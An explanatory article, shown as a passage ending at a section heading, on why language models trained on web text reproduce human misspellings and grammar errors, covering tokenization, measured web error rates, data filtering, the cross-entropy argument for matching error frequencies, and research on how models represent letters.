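# Why language models reproduce human spelling and grammar errors

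## Word prediction and the errors found in human writing

The sentence "I should of definately checked" contains two common errors of written English. "Of" replaces "have" because "should of" and "should've" sound the same in ordinary speech. "Definately" replaces "definitely" because the sound of the weak vowel in the middle of the word doesn't show how to spell it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no access to sound if it learns from text alone. It still gives this sentence a much higher probability than it gives most other garbled versions of the same words, because it learns from text that people wrote, errors included.

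People might reasonably expect a program that has processed trillions of words to write without spelling or grammar errors, or to misspell words as often as the writers of its training text. Each expectation fits some models better than others, and much depends on which stages of training a model has gone through.

### Predicting one token at a time

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. A token is either a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Each model has a fixed set of tokens, and the model JD.com describes in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) has about 129,000. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital letter, or a space or bracket before the word, changes the split, and the variants listed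 in the paper use 22 different tokens in total. A misspelling can also change the split. The model receives the identity of each token, but no list of the letters inside it.

Suppose the text so far is "I should". The model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the numbers add up to one. "Have" and "be" get large shares, "of" a small one, "purple" next to nothing. Another part of the software then draws one token at random in proportion to those shares, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities. If "have" stood at 0.2 and "of" at 0.002 (invented figures), a thousand draws would bring up "have" about two hundred times and "of" about twice. Repeating the step produces a passage, and the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities along the way:

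P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens and the upright bar means "given". The usual last step of the computation never yields an exact zero, so every string of tokens has some probability. The question is therefore why "definately" gets a much higher probability than "defiqitely".

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each token in existing text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. No one marks which spellings are correct, so the procedure relies only on the training distribution, meaning the frequencies with which pieces of text follow one another in the data. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model, and it continues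 documents. Given the start of an angry forum post, it tends to continue the post in the same angry style.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. JD.com pretrained its model on more than 20 trillion tokens, then trained it on selected example answers, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The company published both the base model and the post-trained versions. Most people use only post-trained models, so a chatbot's clean spelling is poor evidence of what pretraining teaches.

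### Human errors and their causes

Linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing something, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), discusses this distinction. It matters for prediction because writers who share a gap in their knowledge tend to produce the same wrong form, thousands of times over, while careless mistakes are more varied.

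Typing slips are careless errors, made by writers who know the spelling but mistype it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four forms. The writer hits a neighbouring key instead of the right one ("ideaa" for "ideas"), hits an extra key alongside it ("greenm"), misses a key ("coorless"), or swaps two letters ("furioulsy"), often because the two hands are out of sync. Slips are more common in long words than in short ones, and they tend to occur in the middle or at the end of a word. *Orthographic Errors in Web Pages* (Ringlstetter, Schulz and Mihov, 2006) puts the number of slipped variants of a word at roughly 16 times its number of letters, which makes about 160 for "definitely". Apart from a few frequent ones such as "teh", any particular slip is rare.

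Sound-based misspellings have fewer possible forms, because a reader must be able to pronounce the wrong spelling like the right one. Examples include "definately", "seperate" and "recieve". The writer knows how the word sounds and spells it from that. When people write in a second language, the sounds of their first language interfere. For *Bi-Phone*, Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023) asked native speakers of three Indian languages to judge English misspellings of this kind. The judges found some highly plausible, including "bery" for "very" from a Bengali speaker and "pactirial" for "bacterial" from a Tamil speaker. These spellings may well match the sound the writer has in mind, even where a native English speaker would hear a difference.

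A homophone error replaces one word with another that sounds the same, such as "their" for "there". People who know the difference still make this error because writers recall words partly by sound, and the wrong spelling can come to mind first. Writing "should of" for "should've" happens the same way. A simple spelling checker misses these errors because each word is in the dictionary.

Sometimes the wrong word also makes some sense. "Free reign" is a mistake for "free rein", which refers to a rider holding the reins loosely so the horse can choose its way, but a writer who doesn't know this can take the phrase to mean a monarch's freedom. Linguists call such a reinterpreted phrase an eggcorn, after a mishearing of "acorn". Other examples are "for all intensive purposes" and "old-timers' disease". The term dates from a September 2003 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, according to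 the blog's *Ancient eggcorns* (2023). Eggcorns are unusually persistent because the writer has a reason to think the phrase is correct and will write it the same way next time.

Grammar errors have less to do with sound. In "the key to the cabinets are", the verb agrees with the nearby plural "cabinets" instead of its subject, "key". This is called agreement attraction, and it happens in people because it is hard to keep the subject's number in mind when another noun comes before the verb. Models make such errors too, possibly for different reasons. Agreement also fails without an intervening noun of the wrong number. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020) quotes a website on which "they" develop good relationships with swimmers and members "and promotes programs". There is no singular noun near that verb, and the writer seems to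 have lost track of the subject nine words earlier.

"Teached" has a different cause. Speakers have to memorize the past tense of each irregular verb, and when they don't recall "taught" in time, they add the regular "-ed" ending. Small children and adults learning English make this error.

Some odd spellings are deliberate. Sperduti and Moreo point to lengthened words, such as "wooow", and to spellings that spammers devise to get past filters. Some sociolinguists object to the word "misspelling" and prefer "variation". The writer's intention makes no difference in pretraining, because the model learns to predict a deliberate "wooow" as it would any other string in its training text.

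For some time even the largest language models answered that "strawberry" contains two Rs instead of three, a mistake people hardly ever make. Rabe and colleagues, like many others, attribute the error to tokens, because a model that receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" has to have learned separately which letters each token contains. They trained a small model of the ordinary design, which completed a sentence about the number of Rs in "strawberry" with "2" and answered only 12.6% of letter-counting questions correctly on words of four to ten letters. In November 2025 leading models answered the plain strawberry question correctly but still made mistakes on variants of it. Imitation is an unlikely source of this error, since so few people had ever written it. It is a more likely source of "definately", because a very large number of people have used that spelling and the tokens offer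 no obvious reason to prefer the "a".

### How often the errors occur

Rates of misspelling depend heavily on who is writing and whether anyone checks the result. A summary of older studies posted to Corpora-List, a mailing list for researchers who work with text collections, gives about 0.5 errors per 1,000 words for the Associated Press news agency and 25 per 1,000 for secondary-school pupils writing by hand.

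Ringlstetter and colleagues made one of the earliest serious counts of spelling errors on the web. They generated millions of plausible misspellings by rule, removed those that were real words, and looked for the rest in pages they had gathered by searching for random combinations of common words. Two English collections, of roughly 7 to 8 million words each, averaged 2.5 and 2.2 errors per 1,000 words. Checks by hand showed that the list caught about 62% of real errors and also flagged some correct words, so the true rate was probably about 1.4 times higher. The cleanest four-fifths of pages had only 0.67 errors per 1,000 words, and a small number of very bad pages contained a large share of the remaining errors.

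Flachs and colleagues drew random English websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded incomplete and duplicate sentences. Two expert annotators then made the fewest changes needed to make each remaining sentence grammatical. About a quarter of the sentences in the test set needed at least one change, though the annotators agreed only moderately on which ones, so that figure is uncertain. General sites had 209 errors per 10,000 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), of which 3.8 were misspellings. A set restricted to government, university, military and museum addresses had 147 errors per 10,000 tokens, of which 2.4 were misspellings. On general sites, errors of grammar, punctuation and word choice therefore outnumbered misspellings by more than fifty to one.

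| Kind of text | Spelling errors per 10,000 words or tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| School pupils' handwritten essays | 250 | Corpora-List |
| Web chat, guest books, mailing lists | 69 | Ringlstetter and colleagues |
| Yahoo Answers posts | 68 | Flachs and colleagues |
| Essays by native English students | 51 | Flachs and colleagues |
| Private web pages | 28 | Ringlstetter and colleagues |
| Professional web pages | 13 | Ringlstetter and colleagues |
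| Associated Press | 5 | Corpora-List |
| General websites, after cleaning | 3.8 | Flachs and colleagues |
| Government, university and similar sites, after cleaning | 2.4 | Flachs and colleagues |

The rows come from different methods and different decades, so small gaps between them mean little. But the 2006 average for the web, about 24 per 10,000, is some six times the 2020 figure for general sites. Better spelling checkers may account for part of that gap, but data cleaning probably matters more, since Flachs and colleagues had removed the fragments and lists common on bad pages from the 2020 data. The cleanest four-fifths of the 2006 pages had 6.7 per 10,000, which is much closer to the 2020 figure.

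The gap between edited and unedited writing appears in Chinese as well. For *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial proofreading products over 4 million characters and checked by hand what they flagged. Professional text, mostly from government portals, had 4.06 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters, and text from online forums had 13.62. These figures include grammar errors and some factual errors as well as wrong words, and exclude any errors the products didn't flag. Sperduti and Moreo date the spread of unedited writing on the web to around 2010, before which most web text was moderately well curated.

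For predicting the next token, the average error rate over all words matters less than the rate for a particular word. Ringlstetter and colleagues collected Google hit counts for several misspellings. "Definitely" returned 10.8 million hits and "definately" 1.27 million, so the misspelling made up over a tenth of the total. For "millenium" the share was nearly a fifth, and for "catagory" it was about half of one per cent. These counts are not present-day probabilities, because they are twenty years old, count pages rather than uses, and include pages that list common misspellings. They still suggest that error rates differ widely between words. A model that matched such text would need a separate error rate for each word, high where many people are unsure of the same spelling and close to zero elsewhere.

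### Searching the web for one accent

Most counts of this kind identify wrong words but give little information about what caused the errors. Gupta and colleagues looked for misspellings caused by the influence of a writer's first language, using Common Crawl data without the usual cleaning.

Bi-Phone is a model that generates misspellings of English words based on how their sounds change when software converts them to another script and back. An English word converted to Hindi script and back often returns changed, because Hindi spelling merges sounds that English keeps apart. For example, "where" comes back as "vare". Counts from a large dictionary of such round trips show which sounds replace which. Bi-Phone applies the most frequent replacements to an English word and then picks likely spellings for the altered sounds. With Hindi as the first language, it generated ten misspellings for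 each of the 10,000 most common English words, along with other words frequent in Common Crawl.

The search covered 31.8 million sentences, each with at least one word missing from an English dictionary. A match alone is weak evidence, because "vare", for example, is also an old word for a weasel. The researchers therefore scored each match by how often the correct word appears between the same two words elsewhere. At the threshold the paper highlights, the search found 362,472 sentences, or 1.14% of the pool. Bilingual raters judged a sample of these and accepted roughly 70% of the corrections, which implies about 250,000 genuine cases.

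The 1.14% is a share of sentences that already contained an unfamiliar word, so the share of all web sentences would be lower. The method also cannot identify a writer's first language, since anyone might type "thay" for "they". But the search still found hundreds of thousands of misspellings, even though it covered only one first language and at most ten wrong spellings per word. An error that looks like one writer's quirk can be a regular pattern across a web crawl, and models learn such patterns in pretraining.

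### What cleaning removes and what it leaves

Developers tend to start from the same web crawl, Common Crawl, and process it before training. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for personal devices, notes that three of its data sources, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and the web part of Dolma 3, derive from Common Crawl. Dolma 3 is the open dataset behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. Its documentation, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents, filtering them by rules, removing duplicates, and upsampling by quality so that better-scoring documents make up more of the training mix.

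The filtering rules are designed to remove junk text. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on an open Korean model, identifies incomplete sentences as a common source of poor training signal. JD.com's pipeline removes menus and boilerplate, blocks malicious sites, drops repetitive pages and keeps only English and Chinese text. Such rules leave a fluent paragraph with one misspelled word unchanged.

Removing duplicates has little to do with spelling either, though it does change how often errors and correct words appear. When a thousand sites copy the same article with the same error, deduplication leaves one instance of the error, along with one instance of the correct words around it. This step removed 11.6% of the tokens in the mixture for *MobileLLM-R2*. JD.com's method treats two documents as copies when they share at least 90% of their short overlapping word sequences. Two copies of a 500-word article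 that differ by a single misspelling share about 97% of their seven-word sequences, so only one is kept, and it may be the one with the error.

Quality scoring is the step that can detect errors. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists "grammatical correctness" among the measures that a scoring model applies to each document, along with factual accuracy, coherence, information density and several others. JD.com keeps the documents with high combined scores. A page full of mistakes will probably fail, but a knowledgeable page with two agreement errors and a "definately" may well pass with its errors intact, because JD.com keeps or rejects whole documents and nobody corrects the text that stays.

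Ringlstetter and colleagues tested a filter based only on spelling, which rejected any page with too many entries from a list of known misspellings. In one test it rejected about one page in eight. The rejected pages averaged 16.81 errors per 1,000 words and the accepted ones 1.08, against roughly 3 for the whole test set. The filter therefore cut the error rate by about two-thirds, but it could not remove the remaining errors, which were spread thinly over good pages. It also could not detect errors made up of real words, such as "their" for "there", "free reign" and "should of", and removed them only when they appeared on a page with many misspellings. Modern scoring models can take context into account and should do better on such errors, but they also score whole documents.

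Training data written by other models further dilutes human errors, since it presumably contains few misspellings. JD.com had a model rewrite web passages in new styles, and in a later stage of pretraining it raised the share of synthetic text above 60% of all tokens. Dolma 3's main pretraining mix, by contrast, consists of 5.9 trillion tokens of "natural data", such as web pages, academic papers and code.

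The cleaned websites that Flachs and colleagues examined had between 2.4 and 3.8 misspellings per 10,000 tokens. At that rate, Dolma 3's mix would contain between 1.4 and 2.2 billion misspelled words. The true figure could well be lower, because the mix includes code and academic papers, which are not ordinary web text, and a model's tokens are often shorter than words. Even a tenth of the estimate would be more than a hundred million misspellings.

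Zhao and colleagues inserted typos into test questions. Some were realistic for the keyboard, while others changed letters without regard to its layout. The models did better with the realistic typos. The researchers suggest this is because similar typos appeared in the pretraining data, though realistic typos might also be easier to recover from for some other reason.

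## Why training rewards predicting errors as often as people make them

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy, which is the average loss over every position in the training text. The loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, this loss is 1 bit if the probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. It is zero only if the probability was 1.

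### Where the loss is lowest

Different writers continue the same words in different ways. Take all the positions in the training text that follow the same words. Write p(x) for the share of them at which token x came next, and q(x) for the probability the model gives to x. The average loss at those positions is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The text fixes p, so training can change only q.

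To find the best q, compare any model with one whose probabilities equal the frequencies. The difference between their losses is

H(p, q) − H(p, p) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

This difference can't be negative. The natural logarithm of a positive number y is at most y − 1, and equals y − 1 only when y is 1. If we substitute q(x)/p(x) for y, multiply both sides by p(x), and add up over every token that occurs in the text, the right-hand side becomes the sum of the q(x) minus the sum of the p(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So the sum of p(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)] is zero or less. Inverting the fraction reverses the sign, so the difference in loss, which is the sum of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)], is zero or more. It is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the training frequencies, for misspellings as well as correct spellings.

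The same algebra splits the loss into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p), short for H(p, p), is the entropy of the text, the loss that remains even for a predictor that knows every frequency exactly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) contrasts "The capital of France is", where entropy is low because the next word is nearly certain, with "The story begins with", where entropy is high because many words would fit.

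D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to store text from p with a code designed for q. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) averages the split between entropy and divergence over all contexts. Since the entropy depends only on the data, training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence.

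Most of a good model's loss is entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy of its test text at about 0.71 bits per byte, where a byte is one letter or space of ordinary English. This estimate is the lowest loss that any of the tested models reached. A model's loss can't fall below the entropy, so the true entropy is probably somewhat lower.

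Neither part of the loss measures correctness. As Aboulalaâ points out, a high probability means only that a sequence is typical.

### One word with three spellings

Suppose writers meant "definitely" 100 times in the training text, and wrote "definitely" 90 times, "definately" 8 times and "definitly" twice. These counts are invented, and the example assumes that the model predicts the whole word at once. A real model would probably receive each misspelling as several fragments, but the losses on the fragments add up to the loss on the whole word.

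One model matches these frequencies. Another gives "definitely" a probability of 99.8% and each misspelling 0.1%, which comes close to an idealised writer who knows every rule of spelling and grammar and never makes a mistake.

| Spelling in the text | Share | Loss of the matching model (bits) | Loss of the near-idealised writer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitely | 90% | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| definately | 8% | 3.64 | 9.97 |
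| definitly | 2% | 5.64 | 9.97 |
| Average per occurrence | | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Compared with the matching model, the near-idealised writer's total loss is about 13 bits lower on the 90 correct spellings and about 59 bits higher on the 10 wrong ones. Overall, its loss is 46 bits higher, or 0.46 bits per occurrence, and this excess per occurrence is its Kullback–Leibler divergence. The matching model's loss of 0.54 bits per occurrence is all entropy. A fully idealised writer, with a probability of zero for every misspelling, would have an infinite loss at the first "definately". Predicting too many errors also increases the loss. A model that gives the three spellings probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% loses 0.72 bits per occurrence.

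The adjustments made during training also balance when the model predicts errors as often as people make them. For each token, the model computes a raw score, which a standard formula turns into a probability. Let q be the model's current probability for "definitely". When "definitely" comes next, training raises its score in proportion to 1 − q. When a misspelling comes next, training lowers the score of "definitely" in proportion to q. Suppose 90 of 100 occurrences are spelled correctly. At q = 0.9, the 90 increases of 0.1 cancel the 10 decreases of 0.9. At q = 0.998, the increases total 0.18 and the decreases 9.98, so training moves a model that almost always predicts the correct spelling back towards predicting errors.

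Training that counted only how often the model's top guess was right would not have this effect, because both models would score 90 out of 100 by always guessing "definitely". Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected result. Aboulalaâ notes that the logarithmic loss is essentially the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened.

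The direction of the divergence also matters. Pretraining uses D(p ‖ q), which averages over the text that people wrote, so it penalizes the model for giving low probability to that text, including its errors. The reverse, D(q ‖ p), averages over what the model would write. For a model that always wrote "definitely", D(q ‖ p) would be only 0.15 bits, while D(p ‖ q) would be infinite.

Still, getting error rates right reduces the total loss only slightly. Flachs and colleagues counted 3.8 misspellings per 10,000 tokens on general websites. If a model that ignores misspellings loses 6 extra bits on each, as the near-idealised writer does on "definately", it loses a little over 20 bits per 10,000 tokens. At 0.71 bits per byte and roughly five bytes per token, the entropy of that much text is about 35,000 bits. Misspellings would therefore account for less than a tenth of one per cent, and the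 share is smaller still because a model that ignores them predicts correct words slightly better. A small model can probably reduce its loss more by learning almost anything else, so it should learn the rates of frequent misspellings long before those of rare ones. Errors of grammar, punctuation and word choice are far more common and presumably account for more of the loss.

Real models also don't reach the minimum. Aboulalaâ observes that no setting of a model's internal numbers reproduces the true distribution exactly, so training can at best find the closest one available. Small mismatches may also build up over a long output. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* shows that, in the worst case, low cross-entropy gives little control over the text a model generates. A base model that did match the invented counts would write "definately" 8% of the time if the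 software drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If a temperature setting changed those probabilities first, the misspelling would appear more or less often.

### Errors that clean text would still produce

A model can also make errors that nobody wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to explain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods in a model's output, but their argument covers errors of any kind, including spelling errors. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

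They connect producing valid text with the simpler job of recognizing it. Imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half come at random from a list of possible errors. "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem states that

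err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is the share of test items it labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid texts, and |E| is the number of errors. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

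To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of the errors as valid. Each of them has a model probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they have more than a tenth of the model's probability, and the model generates them more than a tenth of the time. If the classifier also rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training distribution, then a tenth of the model's probability, give or take δ, lies at or below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. These errors are separate from the accepted ones, which lie above the threshold, so the two amounts add up. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

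The researchers also use the cross-entropy to argue that δ should be small. If a model put too much or too little total probability on the texts above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would reduce its loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should finish pretraining with δ close to zero. This is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between probabilities and actual frequencies. Reinforcement learning can later disturb this calibration.

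When δ is small and there are far more possible errors than valid texts, a base model must make errors wherever valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Birthdays are the clearest example, because each person has 364 wrong dates and the right one can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute letter-counting errors, like the one with "strawberry", to a poor model, because DeepSeek-R1, which writes out the letters before answering, counts them reliably.

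Spelling is one of the easier cases, and the *Nature* version lists it with grammar and politeness among the learnable patterns that lead to low error rates. English spelling isn't very regular, but a model learns "definitely" because the correct spelling appears an enormous number of times in the training text, whereas an obscure birthday may appear once. A model can separate "definitely" from its misspellings almost perfectly, so err_IIV is near zero and the theorem predicts hardly any errors. The spelling of a surname that appears only once would be harder to learn, more like the birthday.

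This argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, which is false in the spelling example, where "definately" appears 8% of the time. In the theorem's setting, a model that matched its training text perfectly would make no errors, so any errors come from finite data or poor model design. In the spelling example, a model that matched its text perfectly would still misspell the word one time in ten. More data and better models should therefore reduce invented birthdays, but should bring the model's rate of "definately" closer to the rate in the text. Kalai and colleagues discuss copied errors separately, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". They give no theorem for copied errors, since the connection is plain enough, and add only that flawed training text may push error rates above their bound.

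False beliefs can spread from training text in the same way as misspellings. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it brings seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of questions truthfully, against 94% for a person, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the training distribution better. That trend has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, and that post-training appears to raise them a good deal further. Perhaps larger models are better at recognizing when a question calls for a careful answer, which would change the frequencies they have to match. TruthfulQA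 remains a standard benchmark, but a high score is now weak evidence that a model has stopped copying false beliefs, because surface patterns can reveal many of the right answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The new version offers two answers to each question, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could still separate right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy using six surface features, mainly the number of negations.

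### Predicting an error and making one

A model that gives "definately" a probability of 8% may still be a good speller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write, including their errors, is harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models.) One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the text from left to right would have to factor each product. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper report what they observed, but a model has to predict the outcome of the experiment.

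For errors, he gives the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. Reproducing those mistakes when she plays the part doesn't make her equally prone to them.

Predicting "definately" takes more knowledge than writing it. The writer needed only the sound of the word and a guess at one vowel. A predictor needs the correct spelling, the likely misspellings and the frequency of each, and it can do better by working out who is writing. Suppose the invented counts come from two groups of people. Nine occurrences in ten are by people who always spell the word correctly, and the rest are by people who always misspell it, choosing "definately" four times out of five. A model that could identify the group from the earlier text would have an average loss of 0.07 bits per occurrence, compared with 0.54 for a model that knew only the overall frequencies.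 Training thus rewards a model for learning the spelling habits of different writers.

Typing slips fit the argument less well. Which of the 160 or so possible slips in "definitely" occurs depends largely on chance. Even a predictor with a complete record of the writer's past work couldn't predict which key the finger would miss. It can only give each slip a small probability, and the loss that remains is part of the entropy. Greater intelligence would help very little, because the overall rate of slips is fairly easy to learn and a particular slip is nearly impossible to foresee.

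Systematic errors also pose a difficulty, because the easiest way to predict one may be to repeat the process that causes it. A model that had learned how letters correspond to sounds could arrive at "definately" in much the same way as the people who write it. It would then be predicting the error by imitating its cause, which would greatly weaken the contrast between predicting and imitating in Yudkowsky's title. In a review of Yudkowsky's post, one reader makes a related objection, accepting that the training task is prediction but finding little support in the post for the conclusion that GPTs themselves are predictors.

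Several writers argue that we can't infer what kind of system a model is from the task it was trained on. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing arithmetic is usually thinking about neither. Similarly, training on prediction shaped the model's internal workings without requiring them to resemble a table of word frequencies. Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. Even for this simple task, Claude had developed an intricate geometric method of comparing positions that nobody had designed.

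*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" describes how engineers build the models but understates what the models can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism but objects to inferring a finished product's abilities from it. Post-training changes the model's probabilities, and other software can change the outcome without changing those probabilities. The paper's example is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored at most 0.44. Similarly, a spelling checker attached to a base model would remove many misspellings without changing the model's predictions.

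*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) puts more weight on the training task, arguing that the function a system performs strongly influences what the system is like, and that next-word prediction leaves recognizable marks on a model's behaviour. In the spelling example, this is largely right about the model's output. Anyone who knows the counts can predict, without examining the model's internal workings, that a well-trained base model should give the three spellings probabilities of roughly 90%, 8% and 2%.

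The 8% is compatible with the model knowing the correct spelling well. After the words "The correct spelling is", most writers presumably put "definitely", so the same training rewards the model for giving that spelling nearly all the probability. A person who believed "definately" was correct would write it there too.

The counts also don't determine how the model arrives at its probabilities. A stored list of spellings and their frequencies would have exactly the same loss on this word as a model that worked out likely misspellings from sound. The two would differ on a misspelling absent from the training text. The list would give it no more probability than any other unfamiliar string, while the sound-based model would give it more if it could be pronounced like the correct word.

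## How a text-only model represents misspellings and the sound of words

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model receives it. It has a single token for "Mississippi" with a space in front, but none for "Misissippi", which it cuts into " Mis", "iss" and "ippi". The model receives each token as a number, so dropping one "s" changes its input from 13797 to 31281, 747 and 12715.

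A typo can also split a short word into unrelated tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to age.

### Writing an error in several steps

A model that writes "Misissippi" has to produce three tokens in a row, so the probability of the misspelling is a product:

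P(" Mis") × P("iss" | " Mis") × P("ippi" | " Mis", "iss")

As an invented example, suppose the text so far is "We drove down to", and the next token has a probability of 0.01 of being " Mississippi" and 0.0001 of being " Mis". If "iss" follows " Mis" 30% of the time, and "ippi" comes next 95% of the time, the misspelling "Misissippi" has a probability of about 0.00003, or about one misspelling for every 350 correct spellings.

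The first token drawn, " Mis", largely determines whether the word is misspelled, even though its letters are all correct. In the training text, a correctly spelled "Mississippi" after a space is always a single token, so the model has almost never had to predict the rest of the correct word after " Mis". It gives most of the probability to the endings of other words and of misspellings. Once the model adds "iss", "ippi" is almost the only ending that fits.

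### Letters inside tokens

A model can write "Misissippi" this way without having any information about its letters, though models do learn about letters. *The “spelling miracle”* (2023), an online essay, describes a test in which GPT-3 had to spell out 500 randomly chosen tokens letter by letter, with "T-A-B-L-E" as an example. GPT-3 got 420 right.

Researchers look for the source of such knowledge in the numbers inside a model. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. A stack of layers then transforms these numbers, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word contains an "e", from the model's internal numbers alone.

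Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small model on about 13 billion tokens of web text and probed its embeddings for each letter of the alphabet. The probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 84.0% for the larger GPT-J. People still cite an older figure of about 94% for GPT-J, from Kaushal and Mahowald, but Sato and Sasano point out that it seems to apply only to the letter "z".

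They then retrained their model on altered text to see which clues it had used. In one version, they replaced each token with a random string, always using the same string for the same token. This preserved grammar and meaning, but words with related meanings no longer looked alike, and the probe's accuracy fell to 53.8%. Much of the model's knowledge of letters therefore depends on links between form and meaning. For example, a word that behaves like an adverb probably contains an "l" and a "y".

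Another version replaced every letter at random, which removed all the regularities of English. The researchers expected the probe to score 50%, but it reached 58.2% because the tokenizer still left information about the letters in each token. The tokenizer builds tokens by joining letters in a fixed order of priority, which determines where it splits a string. The letters in a token therefore affect which tokens can appear next to it. With a tokenizer whose rules were known, accuracy on the randomized text was 62.4%. It fell to 50.1% when the researchers swapped the tokens at random, which removed the traces of those rules.

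Misspellings in training text may help a model learn spelling. Capitals, spaces and errors change how a word is split into tokens, and Kaushal and Mahowald proposed that learning the word's letters is more efficient than learning each match between its splits separately. *The “spelling miracle”* recounts how they tested this on simple word-embedding models by splitting some words in unusual ways. The models learned the most about letters when one word in ten was split this way. They learned less with more variation, perhaps because each token then occurred less often. If the result carries over to large language models, misspellings such as "Misissippi" help a model learn which letters are in "Mississippi".

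Text-only models can't always spell their own tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on tokens of five letters or more. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of them perfectly, but Amber 6.7B spelled only 58.86%. Probes of the embeddings found the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but did worse with each letter after it, so the later layers have to reconstruct the rest. In Llama 3, the letters become much easier to detect a little less than halfway through the layers.

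A model that can recite a word's letters in order can't necessarily use them for other tasks. The small ordinary model that Rabe and colleagues trained could name the letter at a given position in a word only 10.3% of the time. It never wrote a word backwards correctly, and typically wrote it forwards instead. Such weaknesses hardly matter for common misspellings, which a model can learn as sequences of tokens like any other, but they matter more for misspellings it hasn't seen before.

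### Recovering the intended word

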